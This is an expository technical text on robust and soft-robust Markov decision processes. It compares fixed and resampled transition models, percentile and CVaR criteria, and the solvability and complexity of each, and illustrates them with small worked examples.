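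Learning can improve the guarantee for other uncertainty sets. In the button example, restricting p to 0 or 1 gives an s-rectangular set that is not convex, and learning nearly doubles the guarantee. Memory can also help when the set links different states, because a transition in one state is then evidence about another.

The remark can also be read more generously. A 2004 revision of the report adds that the optimal policies are "so-called universal" policies, and cites a 1991 paper by Thomas Cover on investment. Cover's universal portfolios are designed to do nearly as well as the best constant portfolio chosen with hindsight. By that standard, a planner should learn even where learning cannot raise the worst case. With p anywhere between 0 and 1, learning from the first press and pressing at random both guarantee 2.37. But the learning policy returns 2.68 if p is 0.7 and 3.60 if p is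 0.9, while random pressing still returns 2.37. As long as p stays fixed, the two policies tie at p = 1/2 and the learning policy is better everywhere else.

Zouitine and colleagues quote the journal version of Iyengar's paper as saying that finding the optimal policy for the static model is NP-hard, which is his reason for working with the dynamic model. For compact sa-rectangular sets, however, a stationary policy that is optimal against the changing adversary is also optimal against the fixed one, so the static problem cannot be harder. The difficulty arises when the set is not rectangular. According to Grand-Clément, finding the best policy with memory is NP-hard in general, even with only two models.

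### What the adversary sees before it chooses

A changing adversary's power depends on what it knows when it chooses. In the table above, it had to choose which button was right before the planner pressed one. If it could choose after the press, it would make the pressed button wrong every time, and every policy would earn 0.

Grand-Clément distinguishes three adversaries by when they choose the transition probabilities for a step. All three know the earlier states and actions.

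| When the adversary chooses | Worst case of a stationary policy | Best guarantee with the buttons, p equal to 0 or 1 |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing the current state and action | same as for one fixed model from the sa-rectangularised set | 0 |
| After seeing the state but before the action | same as for one fixed model from the s-rectangularised set | 2.37 |
| Before seeing the state | depends on how well the adversary can predict the state | 2.37 |

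An adversary who has seen the state and action needs to choose only one row, the distribution of the next state. The original set may link that row to others, but the links have no effect, because the system does not use the other rows at this step and the adversary can choose again at the next. The same reasoning applies to an adversary who has seen only the state, except that it must choose the rows for all actions at that state together.

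For a stationary policy, the worst case is the same whether the planner keeps the model fixed but enlarges the set of models until it is rectangular, or keeps the original set but lets the adversary change the model after seeing the current state. Once the set is rectangular, therefore, allowing the model to change does not make the worst case any worse.

Grand-Clément also proves that some stationary policy is optimal against each of the first two adversaries. This holds for the second even if the set is not convex. In the button example, no planner can therefore do better than pressing at random when the adversary can swap the buttons before each press, although pressing at random is far from the best policy against a fixed p.

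Links between states can still protect the planner if the adversary must choose before seeing the state. In the insurance example from the previous section, the planner earns 1 − p in one starting state and can accept a bet worth 2p − 1 in the other. An adversary who sees the state chooses p = 1 in the first and p = 0 in the second, so the planner can guarantee only 0. An adversary who must choose p beforehand cannot do both, so accepting the bet half the time still guarantees the planner 1/4, the same as when p is fixed permanently.

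Grand-Clément connects this last adversary's problem to partially observable MDPs (POMDPs), in which the decision-maker does not see the full state. The adversary knows the previous state and action and the row it chose for them, but not the current state. That row gives the probability of each possible current state, and the adversary must choose one complete model knowing only this distribution.

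How much the planner gains depends on how uncertain the adversary is. On the mountain road, the driver gains nothing, because the adversary first chooses the model in which the sign points to A and so knows without looking that the driver will be at A. It then switches to the model in which A is closed.

Partial observation by the planner can also separate the two worst cases. In a variant of the button example, the system first moves, out of sight, to a left or a right room. The planner then guesses the room, earns 1 for a correct guess, and starts again. The uncertainty set contains two models, one in which the system always goes left and one in which it always goes right. This set is sa-rectangular because only one state-action pair is uncertain. A planner that could see the room would never guess wrong. Without seeing it, the planner can guarantee at most 4.29 if the direction is fixed,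 because the first guess reveals it, and 2.37 if the direction can change each time. The chain of comparisons fails here at the exchange of max and min. A planner that knew the direction would always guess correctly, but one that cannot see the rooms and may not use memory can guarantee only half as much reward.

### Deadlines

With a finite horizon, the two worst cases can differ even for a policy that takes the same action at every step. In the PRISM example, where the controller had to reach a goal in exactly two steps, the guarantee from playing action a twice fell from 0.24 to 0.16 when p could change, because the adversary benefits if the system leaves early at the first step but stays put at the second. Without a deadline, the adversary faces the same situation each time the system returns to a state, so the same row is always the worst for that state.

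For discounted problems, Nilim and El Ghaoui showed that this gap vanishes at a geometric rate as the horizon grows. A short argument gives a bound. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and r_max, and that the set is compact and either sa-rectangular or convex and s-rectangular. Over an infinite horizon, the best guarantee is the same number V against both adversaries. Stopping after N steps removes rewards worth between 0 and γᴺ r_max/(1 − γ), whatever the policy and the model. Both finite-horizon guarantees therefore lie between V − γᴺ r_max/(1 − γ) and V, and the gap between them is at most

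γᴺ r_max/(1 − γ).

At γ = 0.9 and r_max = 1, the bound is 1.22 for 20 steps, 0.05 for 50 and 0.0003 for 100, so a planner with a long horizon can ignore the gap. For a treatment with six appointments the bound is 5.3, which is too loose to show whether the gap matters, and the planner would have to compute both worst cases.

### Limits on how fast the model can change

Many real systems change slowly. It seems natural to place them between the two extremes by letting the adversary change the model only slightly at each step. Lecarpentier and Rachelson bound the rate of change, and Zouitine and colleagues list their work among several attempts to make robust policies less conservative.

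However, limiting how fast the adversary can change the model may not reduce the harm it can do. If it can start from any model in the set, it can choose the worst one and stay there. It is then at least as harmful as the fixed adversary and at most as harmful as the unrestricted one. Where those two are equally harmful, the slow adversary is as harmful as either.

The limit starts to matter when the planner knows something about the current model, as Lecarpentier and Rachelson assume. Suppose again that pushing the machine now leaves it running with probability 0.9, and that wear can lower this to 0.7. The worst-case return of always pushing then depends on how fast the probability can fall:

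| Largest fall per period | Worst-case return of always pushing |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5.26 |
| 0.01 | 4.58 |
| 0.05 | 3.69 |
| 0.10 | 3.39 |
| no limit, and the fall can come before the first period | 2.70 |

Always nursing returns 3.45, so an operator choosing between the two should push if the limit is 0.05 and nurse if it is 0.10. But the operator can do better than either by changing the action over time. With a limit of 0.10, pushing for two periods and then nursing guarantees 3.82, because the machine cannot deteriorate much before the switch. The worst case and the best policy now both depend on the date. Adding the current survival probability to the state restores a stationary policy, but only if the operator can observe that probability.

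A limit on change also matters when the planner can learn. Suppose that the adversary can swap the two buttons only after every m presses, and that the planner knows when a swap is possible. The planner presses at random at the start of each block of m presses and then uses what it has learned until the block ends. It loses half a reward per block on average, which gives a guarantee of

4.74 − 0.45/(1 − 0.81ᵐ).

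No policy can guarantee more, because an adversary can toss a coin at the start of each block to decide which button is correct, so the policy can only guess on its first press of the block.

| Presses between possible swaps | Best guarantee |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.37 |
| 2 | 3.43 |
| 5 | 4.05 |
| 10 | 4.22 |
| no swaps | 4.29 |

The planner gets most of the benefit of a fixed model even if the buttons stay the same for only five presses. The benefit depends on how long the model lasts compared with how long the planner takes to identify it. Here one press is enough to identify it because the outcomes are certain. If the right button worked only 60% of the time and the wrong one 40%, the planner would need many more presses to tell them apart, and a model that lasted for five presses would be nearly as hard to exploit as one that changed with every press.

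## Soft-robust criteria between the mean and the worst case

A worst-case guarantee does not depend on how likely each model is. If a policy does worst under a model with a probability of one in a thousand, that model alone determines the policy's score. The mean return weights each model by its probability, but large gains under common models can outweigh heavy losses under a rare one. Soft-robust criteria also use the probabilities, but they give extra weight to the models under which the policy does badly.

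### The percentile criterion

Under the percentile criterion, an older compromise, the planner picks the policy with the highest value at risk (VaR), the return that the policy reaches with probability at least α. Lobo and colleagues call this criterion the most common robust objective for planners who have a posterior over models. They object that it is not convex and that it ignores both the mean and how bad the returns below the percentile are.

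The table below shows the first two problems. Each row is a policy evaluated under ten equally likely models, with α = 0.8. The first two rows reuse the lists from the earlier comparison of VaR and CVaR.

| Returns under the ten models | Mean | VaR | CVaR | Half mean, half CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 8, 9, 10, 11 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| −20, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 8, 9, 10, 11 | 4.8 | 5 | −8 | −1.6 |
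| 2, 4, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 4.6 | 5 | 3 | 3.8 |

The percentile criterion rates all three policies equally, although one risks a disastrous return and another caps its return at 5. CVaR gives the disastrous policy a lower score but ties the first policy with the capped one, because it depends only on the returns under the two worst models. The mean ranks the disastrous policy above the capped one. An equal mixture of the mean and CVaR ranks the first policy highest and the disastrous one lowest.

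Because the percentile criterion is not convex, it can penalise hedging. Suppose one policy returns 0 under models 1 and 2 and 10 under the other eight, while another returns 0 under models 3 and 4 and 10 under the rest. Both have a VaR of 10 and a CVaR of 0. If the planner tosses a coin before the run to choose between them, the expected return is 5 under four models and 10 under six. The VaR falls to 5, but the CVaR rises to 5 because the expected return is now at least 5 under every model.

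Planners often approximate the percentile criterion with a robust MDP. They build an ambiguity set that contains the true model with probability α and maximise the worst-case return over it. This return is a lower bound on the VaR but can be far below it. In the first row of the table, a set of eight models chosen without regard to the returns might leave out the two best models. Its worst case would be 2, although the policy returns at least 5 with probability 0.8. Lobo and colleagues cite work showing that sets built as confidence regions are often very large and lead to overly conservative policies.

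### Guarantees that weaken gradually

The term "soft robust" comes from optimisation. An ordinary robust problem requires the same guarantee everywhere in the ambiguity set and none outside it. In *A Soft Robust Model for Optimization Under Ambiguity* (2010), Ben-Tal, Bertsimas and Brown let the level of protection vary smoothly across the set, so a decision may perform somewhat worse in less plausible cases. They also connected this approach to convex risk measures, which include CVaR and its mixtures with the mean.

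Xu and Mannor applied a related idea to MDPs in *Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes*. They start with nested sets of models, each with a confidence level, and consider every distribution over models consistent with those levels. The best policy maximizes expected reward under the worst of these distributions.

Suppose the operator is at least 80% sure that pushing the machine leaves it running with probability between 0.7 and 0.9, and certain that this probability is between 0.5 and 0.95. The worst-case distribution puts probability 0.8 on 0.7 and probability 0.2 on 0.5, the lower ends of the two intervals. If the survival probability is drawn once, always pushing has an expected return of 0.8 × 2.70 + 0.2 × 1.82 ≈ 2.53, which lies between the intervals' worst-case returns of 2.70 and 1.82.

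Xu and Mannor show that their problem reduces to a standard robust MDP with a single ambiguity set. In this example, that set is the interval from 0.66 to 0.91, a weighted average of the two intervals. Its worst case gives a return of 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.66) ≈ 2.46, slightly below 2.53. The returns differ because the reduction uses a new draw at each visit to a state, whereas 2.53 is calculated with a single draw for the whole run.

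Nested sets are a fairly restrictive way to describe partial knowledge of a distribution. *Distributionally Robust Counterpart in Markov Decision Processes* (Yu and Xu, 2015) extended the approach to a much more general class of distribution sets and showed that planners can still find the optimal policy efficiently under mild technical conditions.

### The mean plus CVaR

Lobo and colleagues start from a full posterior and score a policy by

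ρS(π) = (1 − λ) E[ρ(π, P)] + λ CVaR[ρ(π, P)],

where λ is between 0 and 1. At λ = 0 this is the static average return, and at λ = 1 it is the average return over the worst fraction 1 − α of the models. It reaches the worst case only if α is also high enough for that fraction to contain just the worst model. With ten equally likely models, this means α = 0.9 or more.

This score is equivalent to a worst case over a set of possible weights for the models. Let f(ω) be the posterior weight of sampled model ω, and write ρ(ω) for the policy's return under it. CVaR has the form

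CVaR = min over ξ₁ of Σ_ω ξ₁(ω) ρ(ω),

where the weights ξ₁(ω) are non-negative, add up to 1 and satisfy ξ₁(ω) ≤ f(ω)/(1 − α). An adversary who wants a low average gives the lowest returns as much weight as the cap allows. Since the cap multiplies each original weight by 1/(1 − α), the adversary runs out of weight after covering the worst fraction 1 − α of the models.

Substituting this into the score gives

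ρS(π) = min over ξ₁ of Σ_ω [ (1 − λ) f(ω) + λ ξ₁(ω) ] ρ(ω).

Call the expression in square brackets ξ(ω). Because ξ₁(ω) is at least 0, ξ(ω) is at least (1 − λ) f(ω). Because ξ₁(ω) is at most f(ω)/(1 − α), ξ(ω) is at most

(1 − λ) f(ω) + λ f(ω)/(1 − α) = f(ω) (1 − α + λα)/(1 − α).

The new weights also add up to 1. Conversely, if λ > 0, any weights that add up to 1 and respect both bounds come from a permitted ξ₁, namely (ξ − (1 − λ) f)/λ. At λ = 0 the two bounds coincide and leave only the posterior itself. Lobo and colleagues call the set of permitted weights Ξ:

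Ξ = { ξ : Σ_ω ξ(ω) = 1 and (1 − λ) f(ω) ≤ ξ(ω) ≤ f(ω) (1 − α + λα)/(1 − α) for every ω }.

Linear equations and inequalities define Ξ, so it is convex. The score is now

ρS(π) = min over ξ in Ξ of Σ_ω ξ(ω) ρ(π, P_ω).

For the ten returns in the first row of the table, with α = 0.8 and λ = 0.5, each model has an original weight of 0.1 and a new weight between 0.05 and 0.3. The lowest average gives 0.3 to each of the two worst models and 0.05 to each of the other eight:

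0.3 × (2 + 4) + 0.05 × (5 + 6 + 7 + 8 + 8 + 9 + 10 + 11) = 1.8 + 3.2 = 5.

This matches the half-and-half score. Because the worst return has a weight of 0.3, reducing it from 2 to −20 lowers the score by 0.3 × 22 = 6.6, from 5 to −1.6, while the mean falls by only 2.2.

The upper bound stops an unlikely model from dominating the score, and the lower bound ensures that the good models still count. Without the lower bound, the adversary could give 0.3 to each of the three worst models and the remaining 0.1 to the fourth, for a score of 3.9. The other six returns would then not affect the score, and the planner would be maximising the CVaR at a different level.

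The worst weights depend on the policy, so the weights in Ξ are not a revised belief about which models are likely. For example, a model in which pests resist a pesticide is bad for a policy that relies on that pesticide, but may have little effect on one that never uses it.

Other choices of Ξ give other criteria. Wang, Lin and Zhou (2025), in *Bayesian Risk-Sensitive Policy Optimization For MDPs With General Loss Functions*, apply any coherent risk measure to the posterior. Coherent measures satisfy four conditions, one of which rules out penalties for hedging. The paper uses the standard result that a risk measure is coherent exactly when it is the worst expected value over some convex, closed and bounded set of reweightings. VaR has no such set, because a minimum of weighted averages cannot rate an even mixture of two return lists below both of them, as VaR did in the coin-toss example.

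### Moving the average inside the return

The static criterion computes a return under each model and then weights the returns. Lobo and colleagues get a dynamic version by applying the same weights to the transition tables instead:

ρD(π) = min over ξ in Ξ of ρ( π, Σ_ω ξ(ω) P_ω ).

By the earlier proof about resampled models, this describes a system in which an adversary chooses the weights ξ once and the model is then redrawn from ξ at every step. At λ = 0 the adversary has no choice of weights, so ρD is the dynamic average return.

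If a machine's survival probability is 0.5 or 0.9 with equal odds and α = 0.5, the worst half of the posterior is exactly the machine with survival probability 0.5. The bounds in Ξ cap this machine's weight at (1 + λ)/2, and the adversary assigns it the maximum in both versions. The static score is therefore a weighted average of the two machines' returns, 1.82 and 5.26. The dynamic score is the return of a single machine with survival probability 0.7 − 0.2λ.

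| λ | Weight on the bad machine | Static score | Survival probability in the mixture | Dynamic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 3.54 | 0.70 | 2.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.625 | 3.11 | 0.65 | 2.41 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 2.68 | 0.60 | 2.17 |
| 0.75 | 0.875 | 2.25 | 0.55 | 1.98 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.82 | 0.50 | 1.82 |

Down each column, λ moves the score from the mean to the tail. Each row compares the same attitude to risk under two assumptions about the system, a machine type that stays fixed (static) and one that is redrawn at random every period (dynamic). The choice of λ is separate from the choice of assumption, since every λ has both versions and no value of λ turns the static criterion into the dynamic one.

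A risk-neutral planner who uses the mean model scores this policy at 2.70, and a planner who assumes a fixed model and sets λ to 0.5 scores it at 2.68. This similarity is specific to this machine, so it doesn't show that using the mean model is a moderate form of caution. For the robot trying to leave a room, the scores at λ = 0 are the averages found earlier, 0.72 static and 0.81 dynamic, and at λ = 0.5 they are 0.62 and 0.71. The dynamic version is more optimistic for the robot at every λ below 1.

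### When the two versions meet

At λ = 1 both versions give the machine a score of 1.82. This requires two things.

It must be possible to put all the weight on a single model, because averaging the returns and averaging the tables then give the same result. This is possible at α = 0.5, where the tail holds exactly one of the two machines. At α = 0.25 the tail holds three quarters of the posterior, so at λ = 1 the worst weights are 2/3 on the bad machine and 1/3 on the good one, which gives a static score of 2.97 and a dynamic score of 2.33.

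A posterior with many sampled models usually behaves like the second case. With 1,000 equally likely models and α = 0.95, the tail contains 50 models, and the two versions can differ even at λ = 1. The difference is small if the 50 transition tables are similar, but similar returns alone do not guarantee a small difference.

The worst mixture must also be a single model. This holds for the machine, because the return rises with the survival probability and no mixture of 0.5 and 0.9 is below 0.5. It does not hold for the driver with two mountain passes. The driver always gets through under either model, so the static score is 1 whatever the weights, but under the worst mixture, which weights the two models equally, the driver gets through only half the time.

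Suppose the two models are equally likely and α is again 0.5. The weight 1/2 is then available at every λ, since it is the posterior itself. The dynamic score is 1/2 throughout, and increasing λ changes nothing:

| λ | Static | Dynamic | Dynamic, with separate weights at each state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |

At λ = 1, these scores match the worst cases found earlier for the two original models, for their convex hull, and for the set in which each state has its own mixture.

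The last column shows the version that Lobo and colleagues compute for larger problems. They rectangularise the set of mixtures by letting the adversary choose different weights from Ξ at each state, so the resulting score, ρR, is never higher than the dynamic score.

However, it can be higher than the static score. Only one state in the robot example has uncertain transitions, so separate weights give the adversary no further power, and the score at λ = 0.5 is 0.71, above the static score of 0.62. A planner who believes the model is fixed therefore cannot treat ρR as a lower bound on the static score. Rectangularising the set lowers the score, but averaging the tables may raise it by more.

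### What Derman and colleagues average

Derman, Mann and colleagues (2018), in *Soft-Robust Actor-Critic Policy-Gradient*, use the name "soft-robust" for a criterion without λ or CVaR. They fix a distribution over the ambiguity set, which they call ω, and define the objective as

J̄(π) = E[ J_P(π) ],

where J_P(π) is the long-run average reward per step under model P. This definition computes a value for each model and then averages the values, so it looks static. Yet Lobo and colleagues class the criterion as dynamic and describe it as maximising the return of the mean model, ρ(π, E[P]).

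The two descriptions come apart in a proof. For each model, the average reward satisfies the Poisson equation, which plays the role of the Bellman equation for long-run averages:

J_P(π) + V_P(s) = Σ_a π(a | s) [ r(s, a) + Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) V_P(s′) ].

Here V_P(s) measures how much better it is to start in s than in a typical state. Averaging over the models gives the expected value of the product P(s′ | s, a) V_P(s′). Derman and colleagues replace this with the product of the two expected values, which they justify by assuming that the rows at different states are independent.

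As the machine example showed, independence between states is not enough if the system can return to s, because V_P(s′) then also depends on the row at s. Derman and colleagues assume that every model is irreducible, meaning that the system can get from any state to any other, so it can always return to s. In their appendix, they treat repeated visits to a state as visits to different states, each with its own independent draw, which is the resampled model.

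A repairable machine shows that the choice affects the answer. Suppose the running machine stays running with probability p, which is 0.5 or 0.9 with equal odds, and a broken machine returns to service with probability 0.5 each period. It earns 1 per period while running. The long-run average reward is the fraction of time it runs,

0.5/(0.5 + 1 − p),

which is 0.50 for the bad machine and 0.83 for the good one. The stated definition gives their average, 0.67. The mean model has p = 0.7 and gives 0.625. Only one state is uncertain, so the rows are independent, and both models satisfy the other assumptions of the paper. The equation for J̄ is therefore wrong if chance draws p once, and correct for the long-run reward if chance redraws it at every visit.

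Lobo and colleagues correctly describe what the method optimises, since its updates use the mean model. Someone who read only the definition would reasonably call it static. In the terms used above, the method optimises the dynamic criterion at λ = 0, adapted to average rewards.

The planner can make the policy more robust only through the choice of distribution over models. Derman and colleagues suggest putting more weight on pessimistic models. If the planner uses an unmodified posterior, the method solves an ordinary MDP with the posterior mean transition probabilities.

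In their example of a career choice, the weighting changes which option is best. An agent chooses between three ventures that share an unknown chance of success. The boldest gains 100,000 on success and loses 100,000 on failure, an intermediate one gains 5,000 or loses 100, and the safest gains 2,000 or nothing. At the nominal success probability of 0.8, the boldest is best, with an average gain of 60,000. One of the distributions they use puts most of its weight on lower probabilities and has a mean of 0.37. Under that distribution, the boldest venture loses about 26,400 on average, and the intermediate one is best, with an average gain of about 1,780.

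Each episode uses the unknown probability only once, so the example cannot distinguish the static reading from the dynamic one. It also does not distinguish soft robustness from a worst-case criterion based on average rewards, because even at the lowest success probability in the set, 0.1, the intermediate venture earns 410 on average and the safest earns only 200.

### Risk over models and risk over outcomes

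Hau, Petrik and colleagues (2022), in *RASR*, put the soft-robust criteria into one formula. Write R for the random discounted sum of rewards in a run, and ψ for a risk measure. The planner maximises

ψ( E[R | P] ).

The inner average removes the randomness within a model, and ψ then accounts for uncertainty about the model. If P stays fixed and ψ is the mixture of mean and CVaR, the result is the static criterion of Lobo and colleagues. If P is redrawn at random at every step and ψ is the plain average, the result is the mean-model return. Hau and colleagues likewise classify the method of Derman and colleagues as dynamic and that of Lobo and colleagues as static.

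When the model changes at every step and ψ is CVaR, the formula differs from ρD because P stands for the whole sequence of models drawn during the run, and CVaR averages over the worst sequences. For the machine with α = 0.5, this gives about 2.19, compared with 1.82 for ρD at λ = 1. The first value is higher because even an unlucky sequence contains many periods with the good survival probability, whereas in ρD the adversary changes the distribution for every period at once and, in this example, removes the good value completely. CVaR over sequences suits a planner who trusts the distribution but dislikes unlucky draws, while ρD suits one who suspects that the distribution itself is wrong.

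Because all these criteria are neutral about randomness within a model, Hau and colleagues apply a risk measure at both levels:

ψ( ψ(R | P) ).

They obtain a simple answer for the entropic risk measure, which is

ERM(R) = −(1/β) log E[ exp(−βR) ],

where a larger β means more aversion to low rewards. If chance redraws the model independently at each step, the score is the same as the ERM of R under the mean model.

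The result follows from two facts. Applying ERM within each model and then across models gives the same value as applying it once to R, which is not true of CVaR. Also, as shown earlier, every trajectory has the same probability under resampling as under the mean model, so R has the same distribution in both cases. A planner who uses ERM therefore has no reason to separate uncertainty about the model from ordinary randomness, provided that the model is redrawn at each step.

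If the model is fixed, ERM still combines the two levels into one, but the mean model no longer gives the right distribution of R. In the machine example, the mean model underestimates the chance of a very long run. Hau and colleagues chose the dynamic assumption because it makes optimisation easier, and left the static case for later work.

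## Which versions can be solved, and by what algorithms

Planning is easier when the transition model is redrawn at random at every step, because past transitions then give no information about the next one. Suppose a robot has two keys, one of which opens a locked door, and each is equally likely to be the right one. Each attempt takes one period, opening the door earns a reward of 1 and ends the task, and the discount factor γ is 0.9.

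If chance redraws the right key before every attempt, each attempt succeeds with probability 1/2, and every policy returns 0.5/(1 − 0.45) ≈ 0.91. If the right key never changes, the choice of policy matters:

| Policy | Average return when the right key is fixed |
|---|---|
| Always try the same key | 0.50 |
| Try a random key each time | 0.91 |
| Try one key, then the other | 0.95 |

Dynamic programming summarizes everything after the next transition in a single number, v(s′), so it requires all histories that end in the same state to have the same future value. With a fixed key, histories that end at the door can have different future values. A robot that has tried neither key can expect 0.95, while one that has just tried the wrong key will earn 1 on its next attempt.

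### Which objectives allow dynamic programming

Benyamine and colleagues work out which attitudes to model uncertainty are compatible with dynamic programming. They let the planner apply a risk measure ψ to the return across models, and they build a Bellman update by applying the same ψ at each state:

(Tv)(s) = ψ( Σ_a π(a | s) Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) [ r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′) ] ).

The first condition is that the values of every stationary policy satisfy v = Tv. The second is that the best achievable values satisfy the same equation with a maximum over policies. Both must hold for every MDP in which the transition probabilities at different states are independent and the distribution over models has convex support. Without these two restrictions, the conditions would be harder to meet, and even the worst-case objective would fail them.

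They also require ψ to depend only on the probability distribution of the return, not to be constant, and never to give one return a lower score than another if the first is at least as high under every model.

If ψ is also translation-invariant, so that adding a constant to the return adds the same constant to the score, then most of the ordinary theory holds when both conditions are met. Some stationary policy is optimal among all policies, including those with memory, and value iteration finds it. After n updates, the policy falls short of the optimum by at most 2γⁿ/(1 − γ) times the initial policy's shortfall. At γ = 0.9, 73 updates reduce the shortfall to at most 1% of its initial size.

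Only the worst-case and best-case objectives can be solved when the model is fixed. If the model is resampled, the mean can be solved too.

The proof eliminates the alternatives in stages, which small examples illustrate. Suppose the system moves with equal probability to one of two states, each of which then pays 1 with an unknown probability. These two unknown probabilities are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Without discounting and with α = 0.5, the CVaR of each state's value is 1/4, so the Bellman update gives 1/4 at the start. But the return from the start is the average of the two unknown probabilities, and its CVaR is 1/3, because the two states are rarely both bad. CVaR is ruled out because a compatible ψ must be additive for independent quantities.

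The entropic risk measure is additive but does not meet the discounting requirement. It penalises a small gamble proportionately less than a large one, so multiplying an uncertain value by γ does not multiply its score by γ. A representation theorem from statistics implies that any remaining candidate must be a mixture of entropic measures with different degrees of risk aversion. The discounting requirement then restricts the mixture to only the worst case, the mean and the best case.

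Mixing those three does not work either, because the Bellman update can give the wrong score. Suppose a component must pass two tests with independent pass probabilities, each uniform between 0.25 and 0.75, and the planner scores a policy by half its mean plus half its worst case. The score is 0.375 for one test, so the Bellman update gives 0.375² ≈ 0.141 for both. The correct score is half the mean of 0.25 plus half the worst case of 0.0625, or about 0.156. The mean also does not work for fixed models, as shown by the earlier example of a machine with a fixed but unknown survival probability.

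Benyamine and colleagues also prove a version of the result that replaces the third restriction on ψ with a continuity assumption, under which small changes in the distribution of returns cause only small changes in the score. The worst and best cases violate this assumption because a very unlikely model can determine either of them, so only the mean qualifies for resampled models and no score qualifies for fixed ones.

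They summarise what is known about each objective in a table, which looks like this when each kind of uncertainty has its own row:

| Objective | Model | Bellman equations hold | Some stationary policy is optimal | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case or best case, convex rectangular set | fixed | yes | yes | polynomial |
| Worst case or best case, convex rectangular set | resampled | yes | yes | polynomial |
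| Mean | fixed | no | unknown | NP-hard |
| Mean | resampled | yes | yes | polynomial |
| VaR | fixed | no | no | NP-hard |
| VaR | resampled | no | no | NP-hard |

"Polynomial" here assumes a fixed discount factor. "NP-hard" means that a polynomial-time algorithm for the problem would also give polynomial-time algorithms for a large family of problems that have no known ones.

The "unknown" in the table should be a "no". Benyamine and colleagues themselves list the static average among the problems that require memory, and the two-button example confirms it. Suppose the probability that the first button leads to the good state is drawn once, uniformly between 0 and 1, and then stays fixed. Only one state is uncertain and the support is convex, so the example meets their assumptions. Every stationary policy returns 2.37 on average. The policy that uses the result of the first press to choose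 the later ones succeeds on each later press with average probability 2/3 and returns 3.01.

### How hard the fixed-model problems are

Le Tallec proved in 2007 that maximising the average return over just two equally likely models is NP-hard, and Buchholz and Scheftelowitsch proved the same for discounted returns in 2019. Steimle, Kaufman and Denton showed that the problem is also NP-hard over a finite horizon when policies must be deterministic and depend only on the state and the date. *Decomposition Methods for Solving Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Models*, a later paper by Steimle, Ahluwalia and colleagues, considers the same class of policies.

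Lobo and colleagues use the work of Buchholz and Scheftelowitsch to show that their soft-robust objective may have no optimal policy that is both stationary and deterministic, as with the two keys. They also show that finding the best policy is NP-hard, whether or not the planner may randomise. Both derivations set λ or α to 0, which turns the objective into the plain average, so they do not cover CVaR alone at a level such as 0.8. Benyamine and colleagues describe the complexity of CVaR models as unknown.

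For a fixed model, maximising CVaR is NP-hard for every α below 1. The proof takes any problem with two equally likely models and adds an initial step. The two models get a total weight of 1 − α, and the remaining weight α goes to an extra model in which the initial step leads to a state that gives the highest reward for ever. The two original models are then exactly the worst fraction 1 − α, so maximising CVaR means maximising their average return, which is NP-hard.

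### Exact methods for deterministic policies

Small instances of an NP-hard problem may still be solvable. Lobo and colleagues find the best stationary deterministic policy with a mixed-integer linear program, which they call SR-MILP. A linear program maximises a linear function under linear constraints, and a mixed-integer linear program also requires some variables to be whole numbers.

The program computes occupancies under all the sampled models at once. Let u(s, a, ω) be the expected discounted number of times the policy takes action a in state s under model ω, and let π(s, a) be 1 if the policy chooses a in s and 0 otherwise. In the notation used above, the program is

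maximise (1 − λ) Σ_ω f(ω) R(ω) + λ [ b − Σ_ω f(ω) y(ω)/(1 − α) ]

subject to

- R(ω) = Σ_s,a u(s, a, ω) r_ω(s, a), the return under model ω, where r_ω(s, a) is the expected one-step reward;
- y(ω) ≥ b − R(ω) and y(ω) ≥ 0, which reproduce the formula for CVaR;
- Σ_a u(s, a, ω) = p₀(s) + γ Σ_s′,a′ P_ω(s | s′, a′) u(s′, a′, ω), which makes u a valid occupancy;
- 0 ≤ u(s, a, ω) ≤ π(s, a)/(1 − γ), so that the policy only takes actions it has chosen;
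- Σ_a π(s, a) = 1, with every π(s, a) equal to 0 or 1.

Without the last two constraints, the program would split into a separate MDP for each model, and each could use its own policy. The binary variables force all the models to share the same policy. A shared randomised policy would need u(s, a, ω) to equal π(s, a) times the total occupancy of s, which is not a linear constraint because it multiplies two unknowns.

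Lobo and colleagues give a pest-control example in which a farmer chooses among five pesticide levels for each of 51 pest populations. With 100 sampled models, the program has 255 binary variables and 25,500 occupancies, and there are about 4 × 10³⁵ deterministic policies. They solved this instance but write that the method does not scale beyond small problems.

The resulting policy has no memory, but it can still use some of the information that the current state gives about which fixed model applies. The program weights each model's transitions from a state by how much time the system spends there under that model. If large tumours are more common in patients who respond badly to a drug, the dose for a large tumour will mostly reflect those patients. The mean model gives every type of patient the same weight at every tumour size.

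For finite horizons, Steimle and colleagues describe a program that uses values instead of occupancies. Each model m has its own value v_m for every state and date, and the constraint is

v_m(s, t) ≤ r_m(s, a, t) + Σ_s′ P_m(s′ | s, a, t) v_m(s′, t + 1) + M (1 − π(s, a, t)).

If the policy chooses a, the last term is zero and the constraint is the usual Bellman inequality. Otherwise, a large constant M keeps the constraint from binding. Solvers obtain upper bounds by temporarily allowing fractional values of π, but a large M makes those bounds loose.

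Their alternative, policy-based branch and bound, avoids M. If each model could have its own policy, the problem would split into ordinary MDPs, and the weighted sum of their optimal returns is an upper bound on what one shared policy can achieve. For the two keys, this bound is 1 and the true optimum is 0.95. Branch and bound fixes parts of the shared policy and discards any partial policy whose bound is below the return of a complete policy already found. On instances based on machine maintenance, it significantly outperformed the mixed-integer program and solved problems that the program could not. Instances whose models differed most were harder to solve, and planning with the mean model also lost the most return on them.

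### Soft-robust value iteration

For larger problems, Lobo and colleagues replace the static objective with the rectangular dynamic one, ρR, in which an adversary picks separate model weights from Ξ at each state. Dynamic programming then works. Suppose the planner takes action a in state s with probability d(a). Under model ω, this choice is worth

q_ω(d) = Σ_a d(a) Σ_s′ P_ω(s′ | s, a) [ r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′) ],

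and the Bellman update is

(Tv)(s) = max over d of { (1 − λ) Σ_ω f(ω) q_ω(d) + λ CVaR[q_ω(d)] }.

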